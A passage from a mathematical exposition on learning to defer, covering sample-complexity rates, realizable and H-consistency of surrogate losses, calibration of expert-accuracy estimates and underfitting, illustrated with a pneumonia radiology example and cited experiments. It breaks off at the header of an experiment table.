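Deferral also has near-ties that ordinary classification lacks. On an easy image, the program might be right with probability 0.99 and the radiologist with probability 0.98. The margin for deferral is then 0.01, although the margin between the two diagnoses is 0.98. The deferral margin can be this small even when the ideal team makes no errors, as when the program is always right and the radiologist is right 99% of the time. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* describes problems with an error-free solution as a special case of Massart's condition. This is true in classification, where the correct answer then has probability 1 and all others 0, but an error-free solution does not guarantee a large margin in deferral.

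Exact ties don't affect the derivation, which only needs each decision to have a regret of either zero or at least γ. A few near-ties also do little harm. Suppose wrong decisions have a regret of at least 0.2 on 90% of images and at most 0.02 on the other 10%. Getting all the near-ties wrong adds at most 0.002 to deferral regret. To keep the total at 0.05, the surrogate regret must then be 0.0024 instead of 0.0025, which takes about 9% more cases at the 1/√n rate.

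A margin can also help on individual inputs. To route between several trained classifiers, Liu and colleagues refine a router with unlabelled data and compute a confidence interval for the improvement from switching classifiers. With high probability, their method finds the best choice on any input where the interval is narrower than the gap between the best and second-best choices.

### When surrogate regret falls like 1/n

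Training picks the wrong network if that network happens to have a lower loss than the ideal one on the n training cases. Let Z be the wrong network's loss minus the ideal network's loss on a single case, so that the average of Z over the population is the surrogate regret S. With some loss functions, Z can vary a lot even when S is tiny. Random variation of order 1/√n in the training average of Z can then hide a regret of the same order.

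Fewer examples suffice for log-loss when the ideal outputs q belong to the model class. A network with nearly the ideal loss then also has nearly the ideal outputs, so Z is small on most cases. The variance of Z is at most a constant times S, so the random error in its average is at most of order √(S/n). This error exceeds S only when S is below order 1/n.

The constant follows from rewriting the surrogate regret. Let t_i = log(q_i/p_i). Since the p_i and the q_i both sum to 1, the surrogate regret at x equals

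N_x · Σ_i q_i · (t_i + exp(−t_i) − 1).

If no t_i exceeds V, the expression in brackets is at least t_i² · (V + exp(−V) − 1)/V². For the pneumonia system with K = 2 and scores between −1 and 1, V is 2.52, and the average of Z² is at most 8S. Bernstein's inequality, which improves on Hoeffding's when the variance is small, then bounds the probability that a given network with surrogate regret S does at least as well as the ideal one on the training cases by exp(−nS/20). If the class contains N networks, then with probability at least 1−δ,

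surrogate regret ≤ 20·log(N/δ)/n.

This argument needs no margin, but it does need several other conditions:

- The class contains the ideal outputs.
- The scores are bounded, so no output is close to zero. Allowing more extreme scores increases V and the constant.
- The class is not too rich. Models with a fixed number of parameters typically have a rate of 1/n up to logarithms, but more flexible classes can be slower.
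- Training comes close enough to the minimum. An optimisation error of 0.001 would by itself exceed the surrogate regret of 0.000625 that the general bound requires for ε = 0.05.

The derivation applies to L_CE, but most published results of this kind concern ordinary classification. *Elite-Driven Support Vector Machines for Classification* (2026) improves a rate from 1/√n to 1/n for a support-vector-type loss. It also assumes that the class reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss, and adds a condition on near-ties. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) describes how strongly convex losses, such as squared loss, allow fast estimation even when the ideal function is outside the class, if the method may combine several functions. The error is then measured relative to the best function in the class, so the approximation error remains.

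### The four rates

The next table combines the two conditions for γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05. Its fourth column uses the pneumonia system with a class of 1,000 networks and δ = 0.05.

| Conditions | Sufficient number of cases | With c = 1 | With 1,000 networks | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16c²/ε⁴ | 2,560,000 | 1.3 billion | 16 times as many |
| Margin | 16c²/(γ²ε²) | 160,000 | 80 million | 4 times as many |
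| Fast estimation | 4c/ε² | 1,600 | 317,000 | 4 times as many |
| Both | 4c/(γε) | 400 | 79,000 | twice as many |

The constant c differs between rows, so the column with c = 1 only illustrates the formulas. For the 1,000 networks, c is about 22 in the rows with the 1/√n rate and about 198 in the rows with fast estimation. The value of 22 comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

Fast estimation alone lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. No method can guarantee an exponent below 2 without further assumptions, because learning to defer is at least as hard as classification in the worst case. For model classes that meet the conditions above, the exponent of 4 therefore comes from the general proof rather than from deferral itself.

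With both conditions, the formula has the same form as the best possible rate in classification. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy list that rate as d/(hn), up to logarithms, when the population has margin h and the class has VC dimension d and contains the ideal classifier. They also list a result for classes that do not contain the ideal classifier. If two rules in such a class can disagree on unlimited numbers of points, every method may learn no faster than 1/√n, even when the labels have no noise.

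Regret on a particular population can fall much faster than these formulas imply. For instance, when every X-ray has the same probabilities as the example image, the chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially with n. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) proves that rates faster than 1/n are possible for classifiers that first estimate the probabilities and then choose the largest, given a margin condition and limits on the complexity of the population. A cross-entropy deferral system also decides this way, but the theorem covers only two-class problems without a human.

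For deferral, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* gives a lower bound for a fixed population whose cases arrive one at a time. Over T cases, any method that does well on every population must collect on the order of log T human labels at each confidence level where keeping the case is best, because it has to rule out the possibility that the human is better there. If the error probability falls exponentially with the number of labels, lowering it to 1/T takes about log T labels, which is consistent with this bound.

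### Softer conditions on near-ties

Tsybakov's noise condition allows near-ties but requires them to be rare. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* extends it to deferral by including the human among the actions. For some constant A and every t > 0,

P(margin ≤ t) ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α)).

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the weight in L_α. The condition imposes no restriction at α = 0 and approaches a fixed-margin requirement as α approaches 1.

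The proof first brings in P_w, the share of cases on which the system makes a wrong decision. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(deferral regret)² ≤ 4 · P_w · (surrogate regret).

For the network that errs on 5% of images, with a regret of 0.1 on each error, this recovers the factor of 20 lost by applying Jensen's inequality.

The noise condition then limits P_w. If near-ties are rare, a system cannot make many wrong decisions that are all cheap, so P_w is at most κ·(deferral regret)^α, with κ = A^(1−α)/α^α. Substituting this gives

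deferral regret ≤ (4κ · surrogate regret)^(1/(2−α)).

The published theorem has no 4 because it assumes a loss scaled so that deferral regret at x is at most the square root of surrogate regret. It also assumes that the class contains a rule with the lowest possible deferral loss.

If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, then α is 1/2, A is 2.5 and κ is √5, and a deferral regret of 0.05 requires a surrogate regret of 0.00125. With c = 1, that takes 640,000 cases at the 1/√n rate and 800 with fast estimation. Both numbers fall between those with and without a fixed margin of 0.2. In general, the number of cases grows like 1/ε^(4−2α) without fast estimation and 1/ε^(2−α) with it.

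The deferral theorem builds on *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024), which proved the corresponding result for classification with any number of classes. For two classes, the paper also removed a constant from a 2006 bound. That constant would multiply the number of cases needed by 4 with fast estimation and by 16 without it.

These theorems convert one regret into another and do not give a sample size. For two-class problems without a human, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best possible number of cases is of order

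(d + log(1/δ)) / ε^(2−α),

closing a logarithmic gap that had been open for twenty years. Cross-entropy with fast estimation has the same exponent. The lower bound carries over to deferral through the radiologist who is always wrong: a(x) is then zero, so the deferral margin is just the margin between the two diagnoses. The upper bound does not carry over automatically, and no published theorem seems to give a matching number of cases for deferral.

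Tsybakov's condition is too strict about exact ties. If the program and the radiologist are both always right on 60% of images, the margin is zero on all of those images, and the condition fails for every α above 0. Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, propose a weaker condition for classification that counts a case only if the rule being evaluated makes a decision whose regret is above 0 and at most t. Their proof uses the same two steps as above, and both steps also work for deferral. The weaker condition excludes exact ties, which matters more for deferral than for classification because easy images produce many of them. Near-ties still count if the model class contains rules that get them wrong, as it usually does for a flexible network.

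For rejection at a fixed cost, fast rates are possible without any condition on near-ties. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy set the cost of abstaining at 1/2 − p, slightly below the error rate of a coin toss, and obtain a regret of order d·log(n/d)/(np). With d = 10, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the system needs about 10,000 cases instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, they compare their system with the best classifier that never abstains. Their result does not bound deferral regret, which compares a system with the best team, because that team already makes full use of the human.

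## Model classes that do not contain the ideal rule

Fast estimation requires a model class that contains the ideal outputs, and few real classes do. Linear rules cannot follow a curved boundary, and even a neural network has a fixed size. The approximation error that remains sits under the square root, next to the statistical error:

deferral regret ≤ 2·√(c/√n + approximation error).

With c = 1 and an approximation error of 0.01, the bound on deferral regret is 0.283 at 10,000 cases and 0.210 at a million, and it never falls below 0.2. Even with unlimited data, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.05 only if the approximation error is at most 0.000625.

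The deferral regret can come close to 0.2. Suppose every image has the same diagnosis, with no uncertainty, and the radiologist is right 81% of the time. If every function in the class scores that diagnosis and deferral equally, and ties go to the radiologist, the approximation error is just under 0.01 and the deferral regret is 0.19.

The class in that example contains no better rule, so a different loss would not help. It is more frustrating when the class contains a good rule but training on the surrogate produces a different one.

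### A classifier that should specialise

Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups of cases and two possible answers. In the smaller group, a linear boundary separates the answers about as well as possible. The larger group is hard for a linear rule because part of it has a complicated boundary, and in the rest the two answers overlap so much that only side information can separate them. The human has that information and is always right on the larger group.

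If both the classifier and the rejector must be linear, the best team uses the rejector to separate the two groups of cases and the classifier to handle the smaller group. A classifier trained on all cases will probably fit neither group. The classifier needs to leave out the cases the human can handle, so its training has to take the human into account.

Mozannar and Sontag tested a similar setup on 200 randomly generated populations, with ten measurements per case and 1,000 training cases. Their baseline trained one linear model to answer and another to predict whether the human would be right, then used whichever was more confident. Cross-entropy deferral with α = 1, the consistent version, only matched this baseline. Setting α = 0 removes the reward for answering correctly where the human is right. This version was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the baseline on average (95%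 interval 3.7 to 9.1), and as accurate as an oracle given the group each training case came from.

So the inconsistent loss won clearly. Consistency says nothing about which hyperplane a loss will select.

### Realizable consistency

A population is realizable for a model class if some classifier and rejector in the class make no errors on it as a team. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if, on every such population, pushing the surrogate loss towards its lowest value within the class also pushes the team's error rate to zero. Mozannar and Sontag's definition requires that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a surrogate loss within δ of the lowest value guarantees a team error of at most ε. Later papers use the exact minimiser instead, but softmax losses often have none because they approach their lowest value only as the scores grow without limit.

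A class with one adjustable number is enough to show that L_CE fails this test. Suppose 80% of images are healthy, 20% show pneumonia, and the radiologist calls every image healthy. The class starts from these scores and can only multiply them all by a common number s.

| Images | Score for pneumonia | Score for healthy | Score for deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (80%) | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Pneumonia (20%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

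For any positive s, the system sends the healthy images to the radiologist and diagnoses the others itself, so the team makes no errors. For negative s, it correctly answers "healthy" on the healthy images but gets every pneumonia case wrong. L_CE is nevertheless lower at some negative s than at any positive s. The loss includes −log p_y on the healthy images, which penalises the low score for "healthy" even though the radiologist answers those cases. That penalty grows without limit as s increases.

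Mozannar and colleagues' loss, L_RS = −2·log(p_y + 1{m = y}·p_⊥), avoids this penalty. The next table also includes the mean absolute error version, 1 − p_y − 1{m = y}·p_⊥.

| s | Team error | L_CE | L_RS | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.083 (best for L_CE) | 20% | 1.96 | 1.06 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0% | 3.83 | 0.71 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 0% | 32.0 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The proof for L_RS works for any class closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all scores by a constant keeps the result in the class. Linear scores and ordinary neural networks qualify. As the error-free rule's scores are multiplied by a growing constant, the output for the chosen action tends to 1. That action is always right, so L_RS tends to zero.

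Every wrong decision has a loss of at least 0.81. If the system answers wrongly when the human was right, the output for the wrong answer is at least as large as either p_y or p_⊥. So p_y + p_⊥ is at most 2/3, and L_RS is at least −2·log(2/3), or 0.81. If the human was wrong as well, the loss is at least 1.39. The team's error rate is therefore at most L_RS/0.81, which goes to zero as L_RS does.

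This inequality has no square root, so on realizable data an average L_RS of 0.04 guarantees a team error below 5%. The constant in the statistical error can still be large, because bringing L_RS near zero may require large scores, and the bound on the loss grows with the scores.

Three linear scores, one for each of the two answers and one for deferral, cannot exactly reproduce a linear rejector. The system defers only where the deferral score exceeds both answer scores, and that region is the intersection of two halfspaces. Scaling up the deferral score relative to the other two brings the region arbitrarily close to a single halfspace, so the guarantee still covers the linear case.

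The loss is not convex in the scores. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a convex loss with the same guarantee for linear rules would contradict their hardness theorem. In their experiments on realizable data with 30 features, gradient descent still reached zero training error, and the resulting teams made almost no errors on new cases. Of the other methods, only the exact search did as well. L_CE, the one-vs-all loss and the confidence-based methods all failed to find such a rule, although one existed.

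### Which of these losses is also consistent

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether L_RS is also consistent over all functions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* places it in a larger family. Let c be the cost of deferring on a case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If f is the system's action, the deferral loss equals

c · 1{f ≠ y} + (1−c) · 1{f ≠ y and f ≠ ⊥}.

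A wrong answer costs c + (1−c) = 1, and deferral costs c. Replacing the two indicators by a decreasing function Ψ of the softmax outputs gives

L_Ψ = c · Ψ(p_y) + (1−c) · Ψ(p_y + p_⊥).

With Ψ(u) = −log u and c = 1{m ≠ y}, this loss is half of L_RS. The family is realizable-consistent for any such cost if the class is closed under scaling, Ψ(2/3) is positive, and Ψ(u) tends to zero as u tends to 1. The proof is the one above, with Ψ(2/3) in place of 0.81.

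The paper also states that the log-loss and generalised cross-entropy members are consistent when c is the human's error, which would settle the open question. A small example contradicts this. Suppose two diagnoses have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the human always gives the first. The average log-loss is

−0.6 · log(p_1 + p_⊥) − 0.4 · log p_2,

which is lowest, at 0.673, whenever p_2 = 0.4 and the other two outputs add up to 0.6. If they are 0.3 each, the system chooses the second diagnosis. The surrogate regret is then zero and the deferral regret is 0.2. The faulty step in the proof says that exchanging the outputs of the chosen and the more probable diagnosis never raises the loss. Here the exchange raises it to 0.696.

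Generalised cross-entropy with τ = 1.7, the version in the paper's experiments, fails in the same way for probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. The sample size of 16c²/ε⁴ given earlier for this family relied on the same theorem, so it doesn't hold either.

In the example, the human has no information beyond x. When the human does have more information, the minimiser of L_RS can be unique and still wrong. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely given x, and the radiologist is right 65% of the time for each. The loss is minimised by outputs of 0.35 for each diagnosis and 0.30 for deferral, so the system classifies the image itself and is wrong half the time, whereas the radiologist would be wrong 35% of the time. The system defers only if the radiologist's accuracy exceeds two thirds.

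The mean absolute error member, Ψ(u) = 1 − u, does not have this problem. For 0-1 costs, its loss is the probability that the team errs when the system draws its action at random from the softmax outputs. Its average is lowest when the softmax puts all the probability on the best action. The loss equals the mean absolute error version of Mozannar and Sontag's construction, minus a term that training cannot influence, so it has the same calibration function, t/(K+1). The paper proves this bound for any cost between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues are therefore still right that some deferral losses are both consistent and realizable-consistent.

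This member also gives a guarantee when the best rule in the class still makes a few errors. Let e be the lowest team error in a class that is closed under scaling. If the best rule has no ties, scaling up its scores brings its surrogate loss to e, so the lowest surrogate loss in the class is at most e. Each wrong decision has a surrogate loss of at least 1/3, so minimising the surrogate within the class gives a team error of at most 3e. For example, if the best linear team errs on 2% of images, training to the minimum gives an error of at most 6%. A statistical error of c/√n in the surrogate loss adds at most 3c/√n to the team error. The minimum is hard to reach, however, because the loss has small gradients where predictions are worst.

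### Several experts

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* extends the family to E experts. If c_j is the cost of deferring to expert j and p_(j) is the softmax output for doing so, the loss is

(Σ_j c_j + 1 − E) · Ψ(p_y) + Σ_j (1−c_j) · Ψ(p_y + p_(j)).

The first weight can be negative. When there are two experts and both are right, it is −1, and with log-loss the total loss then decreases without bound as p_y approaches zero. The realizable consistency theorem therefore requires Ψ to approach 1 as its argument approaches zero, which excludes the logarithm.

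That condition is not quite enough. With Ψ(u) = 1 − u^0.7, a system that splits its output equally between two correct experts has a loss of −0.23, lower than the zero it would get by choosing one with certainty. If the models in a class can split their output this way only by making mistakes on a small group of other images, the reduction in loss can outweigh those mistakes. The problem disappears if at most one expert is right on any case, because then no weight in the loss is negative. The paper assumes this in its theorem for a classifier trained beforehand, but not here.

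Mean absolute error again needs no extra condition. Its loss is 1 minus the model's total output on the correct actions, and deferral regret is at most K + E times the surrogate regret. Adding an expert increases this factor and so weakens the guarantee, though it may also lower the best achievable error.

The experiments support the guarantee where it applies. One test used synthetic data with an error-free linear solution and two experts, at most one of whom was right on each case. The new losses reached nearly 100% accuracy, while two earlier consistent losses did not. With neural networks on four image datasets, accuracies were similar. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the new loss reached 96.1% and the older ones 95.9% and 95.8%. But the new loss left 27% of the SVHN images to the classifier, compared with 65% and 79% for the older ones.

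### Consistency bounds for a model class

An H-consistency bound is an inequality between regrets that takes the model class into account (H stands for "hypothesis class"). As before, L is the average deferral loss and S the average surrogate loss. Write L*(F) and S*(F) for their lowest values in a class F. For L_CE with 0-1 costs, the bound for any f in the class has the form

[L(f) − L*(F)] + G_L ≤ 2·√([S(f) − S*(F)] + G_S).

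The brackets contain regrets relative to the best function in the class. The other two terms are minimizability gaps. G_S is S*(F) minus the lowest average loss reachable by choosing a function from F separately for each image, and G_L is the same difference for the deferral loss. A gap is positive when no single function in the class suits all the images.

In the earlier example, the radiologist is perfect only on the half of the images with a support device, and the diagnosis probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 throughout. If the class contains only functions that give every image the same scores, the lowest average L_CE is 1.7766. With separate scores for the two groups it would be 1.7694, so G_S is 0.0072. G_L is the difference in team error between deferring everything and deferring only the images with a device, or 0.05. More data would not reduce either gap. The best function in the class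 satisfies the bound, since 0.05 is less than 2√0.0072, or 0.17.

In ordinary classification, the gap is zero on realizable data for common losses and classes closed under scaling, so an H-consistency bound implies realizable consistency. This implication does not hold for deferral. In the class with one adjustable number, an error-free rule exists but the gap for L_CE is still 0.23, so L_CE can have an H-consistency bound and still fail to find an error-free rule.

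*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* combines such a bound with Rademacher complexity. For one expert and cross-entropy, with the constant 2 instead of the paper's 2√2, the result is that with probability at least 1−δ,

[L(f̂) − L*(F)] + G_L ≤ 2·√(4R_n(L_CE) + B·√(2·log(2/δ)/n) + G_S).

The printed theorem has G_S on the left, but the inequality it starts from has G_L. The statistical terms are nearly the same as in the earlier bound, and the minimizability gap replaces the approximation error.

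The gap is never larger than the approximation error, which the paper presents as an advantage, but for many classes the two are equal. This happens when a class can produce every combination of scores on any single image, because choosing the best function in the class for each image is then as good as choosing among all functions. The standard proofs of H-consistency bounds assume this property, and linear models and networks with unbounded weights usually have it. For these classes, the new bound is the same as the old one.

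The approximation error and the gap differ when the class limits the scores on individual images. In the paper's example, a two-class problem with certain answers, exponential loss and scores between −Λ and Λ, the approximation error exceeds the gap by e^(−Λ), which is 0.37 for Λ = 1 and 0.007 for Λ = 5. The pneumonia system is similar when it has two diagnoses and scores between −1 and 1. If every diagnosis is certain and the radiologist is always wrong, the best permitted scores have a loss of log(1 + 2e^(−2)), or 0.24, so the bound with approximation error never falls below 0.98. If the class can give every image its best permitted scores, the gap is zero and the new bound keeps shrinking with more data.

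The square-root function must also hold for the limited class, and it can fail when the limits are tight. If scores must lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a wrong answer in the same situation can have a deferral regret of 1 while its surrogate loss is only 0.033 above the best permitted. The square-root function would limit the regret to 0.37. The gap is therefore an improvement only when the class has bounded scores and the conversion function has been proved for those bounds.

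### Linear models and large networks

For linear models, the approximation error is often too large for the general cross-entropy guarantee to be useful. On small datasets, the exact search avoids the surrogate altogether. Realizable consistency helps if some linear team is almost error-free, but many real problems are far from that condition, including COMPASS, a dataset of about 1,000 defendants with human predictions of reoffending. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* trained linear models on it and got 66.3% team accuracy with L_CE, 66.0% with L_RS and 66.8% with mean absolute error. The standard deviations were 0.5 to 2.3 points over three runs, so these results don't show that any of the losses is better. When a third of the team's decisions are wrong, a guarantee about error-free rules is of little use, and so is a bound of three times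 the lowest error, which is close to 100%.

A large network can come much closer to the ideal outputs, so consistency and the calibration function are more relevant to it. Its complexity term is larger, and training may stop well above the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10H, which adds human labels to CIFAR-10 images, the same experiments with a pretrained network gave 96.3% for L_CE and 96.6% to 96.8% for the realizable-consistent losses.

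The choice of loss mattered more for a small network. Mozannar and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Mozannar and Sontag's simulated experts. L_RS was on average 0.8 points more accurate than the second-best method, and up to 2.8 points. The trainable part of a model determines its model class, so a hospital that freezes a large pretrained network and trains only the last layer has a linear model class, with the approximation error that comes with it.

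## Probability estimates and underfitting in finite samples

Two consistent losses, trained on the same 10,000 cases, can produce very different estimates of the radiologist's accuracy and classifiers of very different quality.

### Reading the radiologist's accuracy from the outputs

The cross-entropy minimiser has p_⊥ = a/(1+a), so the natural estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is

â = p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥).

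For the example image, an output of 0.474 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.9. The ideal output never exceeds 1/2, but the softmax allows any value up to 1. An output of 0.6 would give an estimated accuracy of 1.5, which is impossible. The formula also magnifies small errors. Near 0.474, a change of 0.01 in the output moves the estimate by about 0.036, and an output of 0.504 gives an estimate of 1.02.

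Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was correct exceeded 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. Rounding those estimates down to 1 makes them valid probabilities, but they are still far too high, because the expert is never more than 75% reliable. After rounding, the calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated probability and observed frequency, was 7.58%.

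Using p_⊥ as the estimate is worse. In another test, the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. The ideal output is 0.5 where the expert's true accuracy is 1, and 0.09 where it is 0.1, which implies a calibration error of about 35%. The measured error was 37%.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the problem to the use of symmetric base losses, which treat all K+1 actions alike. Training with such a loss fits the normalised weights q, which add up to 1, but the goal is to estimate K class probabilities that add up to 1 and a separate number a between 0 and 1. A network can therefore produce outputs with p_⊥ above 1/2, which match no possible radiologist. Cao and colleagues proved that every symmetric consistent base loss with a probability estimate has this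 flaw when used in the form ℓ(y) + 1{m = y}·ℓ(⊥). Any bounded estimate is then the unbounded one with a correction applied, such as rounding.

### Two losses with valid estimates

The one-vs-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick turns each score into its own probability with the logistic function s(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)):

L_OvA = −log s(g_y) − Σ_{k≠y} log(1 − s(g_k)) − 1{m = y}·log s(g_⊥) − 1{m ≠ y}·log(1 − s(g_⊥)).

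The last two terms amount to logistic regression on whether the radiologist is right, so s(g_⊥) estimates a(x) directly. In the first CIFAR-10 experiment, the calibration error fell from 7.58% to 3.01%. Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin-lesion images, with a simulated expert who saw patient metadata that the classifier lacked and was right 74% of the time. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's error was 8.0 for one-vs-all and 26.7 for softmax. The drawback of one-vs-all is that the outputs for the K answers need not add up to 1, so a network could give two competing diagnoses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6.

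The asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues keeps an ordinary softmax over the K answers and estimates the radiologist's accuracy as

u = exp(g_⊥) / (exp(g_⊥) + D),

where D is the sum of exp(g_k) over all answers except the highest-scoring one. The training loss is −log of the true answer's softmax output, plus the log-loss of u as a forecast of whether the radiologist is right.

Leaving the top answer out of D keeps the decision rule simple. If the top answer's exponential is T, its softmax output is T/(T + D), which has the same form as u. Since t/(t + D) rises with t, u exceeds the top answer's probability exactly when g_⊥ exceeds the top answer's score. For the example image, the ideal exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2 for the diagnoses and 1.8 for deferral, so u = 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9. Cao and colleagues proved that deferral regret is at most √(2 · surrogate regret), so ψ(t) = t²/2. The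 same bound holds for the classifier's own regret over all images, including deferred ones.

The experiments compared the three losses on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a simulated expert who was 94% or 75% accurate on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40. They also used HateSpeech and the noise-distorted photographs of ImageNet-16H, two datasets that include information about real annotators.

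| Dataset and expert | Measure | L_CE | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% on 60 classes | Calibration error | 11.1% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| | Team error | 18.7% | 19.6% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 75% on 60 classes | Calibration error | 18.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| | Team error | 24.1% | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| HateSpeech | Calibration error | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| | Team error | 8.7% | 9.6% | 8.1% |
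| ImageNet-16H | Calibration error | 22.9% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| | Team error | 15.1% | 14.2% | 12.6% |

Calibration improved every time, but team error didn't always fall. On HateSpeech, one-vs-all had less than half the calibration error of L_CE but a higher team error.

### When a bad estimate changes the decision

A system trained on L_CE compares p_⊥ with the largest p_k. Dividing both by 1 − p_⊥ gives estimates of a and of the top class probability, so the system makes a wrong decision only if errors in these estimates reverse their order. If the outputs for the example image are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25 for the diagnoses and 1.5 for the radiologist. The 1.5 is not a valid probability and would mislead anyone who reads it, but it causes no decision error because the image still correctly goes to the radiologist.

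Now suppose the radiologist's accuracy on such images is only 0.7, and the outputs are 0.44, 0.10 and 0.46. The estimates are 0.81 for the first diagnosis and 0.85 for the radiologist, so the system defers when it should answer. This adds 0.1 to the error probability.

The size of an estimate also matters if the hospital uses it for more than this direct comparison. Suppose the hospital introduces a fee of 0.12 per consultation after training. The example image should then stay with the program, because the radiologist's probability of being correct, minus the fee, is 0.78, and the program's is 0.8. But with outputs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the radiologist's estimate is rounded to 1, which leaves 0.88 after the fee. This is higher than the program's 0.75, so the system defers. A hospital with few radiologist hours might also want to rank images by how much a consultation would help, but rounding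 leaves many images tied at 1.

Limiting the expert's hours also shows how good the classifier is. With the 94% expert in the table, L_CE deferred about 60% of the images. When Cao and colleagues allowed it to defer only 10%, its team error rose from 18.7% to 59.4%. At that limit, the error was 31.9% for one-vs-all and 22.9% for the asymmetric softmax. The classifier trained with L_CE was evidently poor on the images it normally deferred.

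### Why the classifier can underfit

When a diagnosis is certain from the image and the radiologist is always right, the ideal cross-entropy output for that diagnosis is only 1/2. With J perfect experts, each with their own deferral output, this ideal output falls to 1/(1+J).

When all J experts get a case right, the gradient with respect to the true answer's score is (1+J)·p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Training therefore raises the score only until p_y reaches 1/(1+J), whereas ordinary classification keeps raising it until p_y reaches 1. With ten classes and equal outputs at the start, the initial gradient has magnitude 0.90 in ordinary classification, 0.82 with one correct expert and 0.21 with 32.

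If two diagnoses have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, adding experts shrinks both outputs but leaves their ratio at 4 to 1. By the chain rule used earlier for the calibration function, giving both diagnoses equal outputs results in a surrogate regret of at least 0.19, however many experts there are. The usual explanation for underfitting, that a smaller gap between the true class and the other classes makes them easier to confuse in a finite sample, is therefore incomplete.

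The diagnosis's share of the training loss does change. With 32 correct experts, only one of the 33 log-loss terms concerns the diagnosis, and the others compete with it for the same network. The largest possible curvature of the loss also grows in proportion to 1+J. A training step that suits an image no expert can read may therefore be too large for an image every expert can read.

### Remedies for underfitting caused by a fee

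With one expert, the best-studied form of underfitting comes from the weight that L_CE puts on wrong answers when there is a consultation fee β. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022) how much this can flatten the targets. If the expert is always wrong on some image, the ideal output for answer k is (η_k + β)/(1 + Kβ). With K = 100 classes and β = 0.1, an answer that is certain to be correct has a target of only 0.1. On CIFAR-100, with a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert, training accuracy dropped as the fee rose. They did not regard L_CE as prone to underfitting without a fee.

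Their first remedy is to train without the fee and add it afterwards. A softmax over the K answers estimates the class probabilities, and a separate logistic output estimates the expert's error rate e(x). The system then defers when

1 − (largest estimated class probability) ≥ e(x) + β.

The hospital can change β without retraining. The excess cost is at most (1+β) times the average total error in the class probabilities, plus twice the average error in e(x). This remedy therefore requires good probability estimates, whereas L_CE alone requires only the right ranking.

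The second remedy freezes the classifier and retrains the rejector. For a rejector score r, where positive values mean deferral, the loss is

1{h(x) ≠ y}·φ(r) + (1{m ≠ y} + β)·φ(−r),

with φ(r) = log(1 + e^(−r)). The fee affects only the weight on deferral and cannot distort the frozen classifier.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, avoided the extra step. When the expert is wrong, the usual loss adds β·ℓ(k) for every answer k. Their loss adds only the smallest of these terms, which belongs to the network's current favourite answer:

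ℓ(y) + β · 1{m ≠ y} · min_k ℓ(k) + (1−β) · 1{m = y} · ℓ(⊥).

Suppose there are 100 classes, β is 0.1, the expert is right half the time, and the two most likely classes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. The gap between their targets is 0.11 under the usual loss and 0.50 under the new loss, provided the network scores the most likely class highest. The cross-entropy, one-vs-all and asymmetric softmax versions of the new loss are all consistent, and each has a square-root regret bound.

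With β = 0 and cross-entropy, however, the formula reduces to L_CE, so a perfect radiologist still produces a target of 1/2. The threshold method of Narasimhan and colleagues avoids this problem by using separate outputs, so the class probabilities don't share a softmax with deferral.

### More experts, more errors

With J experts, the standard extension of L_CE adds −log p_⊥j for each expert j who is right. The ideal output for answer k is then η_k/(1 + Σ_j a_j), where a_j is the accuracy of expert j on images like x. An additional expert cannot raise the best achievable error, since the system can ignore that expert. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu and colleagues found that adding an expert can still raise the trained system's error, even without a fee.

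The simulated experts specialised in groups of animals in CIFAR-100 or dog breeds in ImageNet. In one ImageNet setup, each expert was 85% accurate on its own five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. MiceBone and Chaoyang are image datasets with labels from several human experts. The proposed correction, PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), works with either cross-entropy or one-vs-all. The table gives team error with the fewest and the most experts, averaged over three runs.

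| Dataset | Number of experts | Cross-entropy | PiCCE with cross-entropy | One-vs-all | PiCCE with one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
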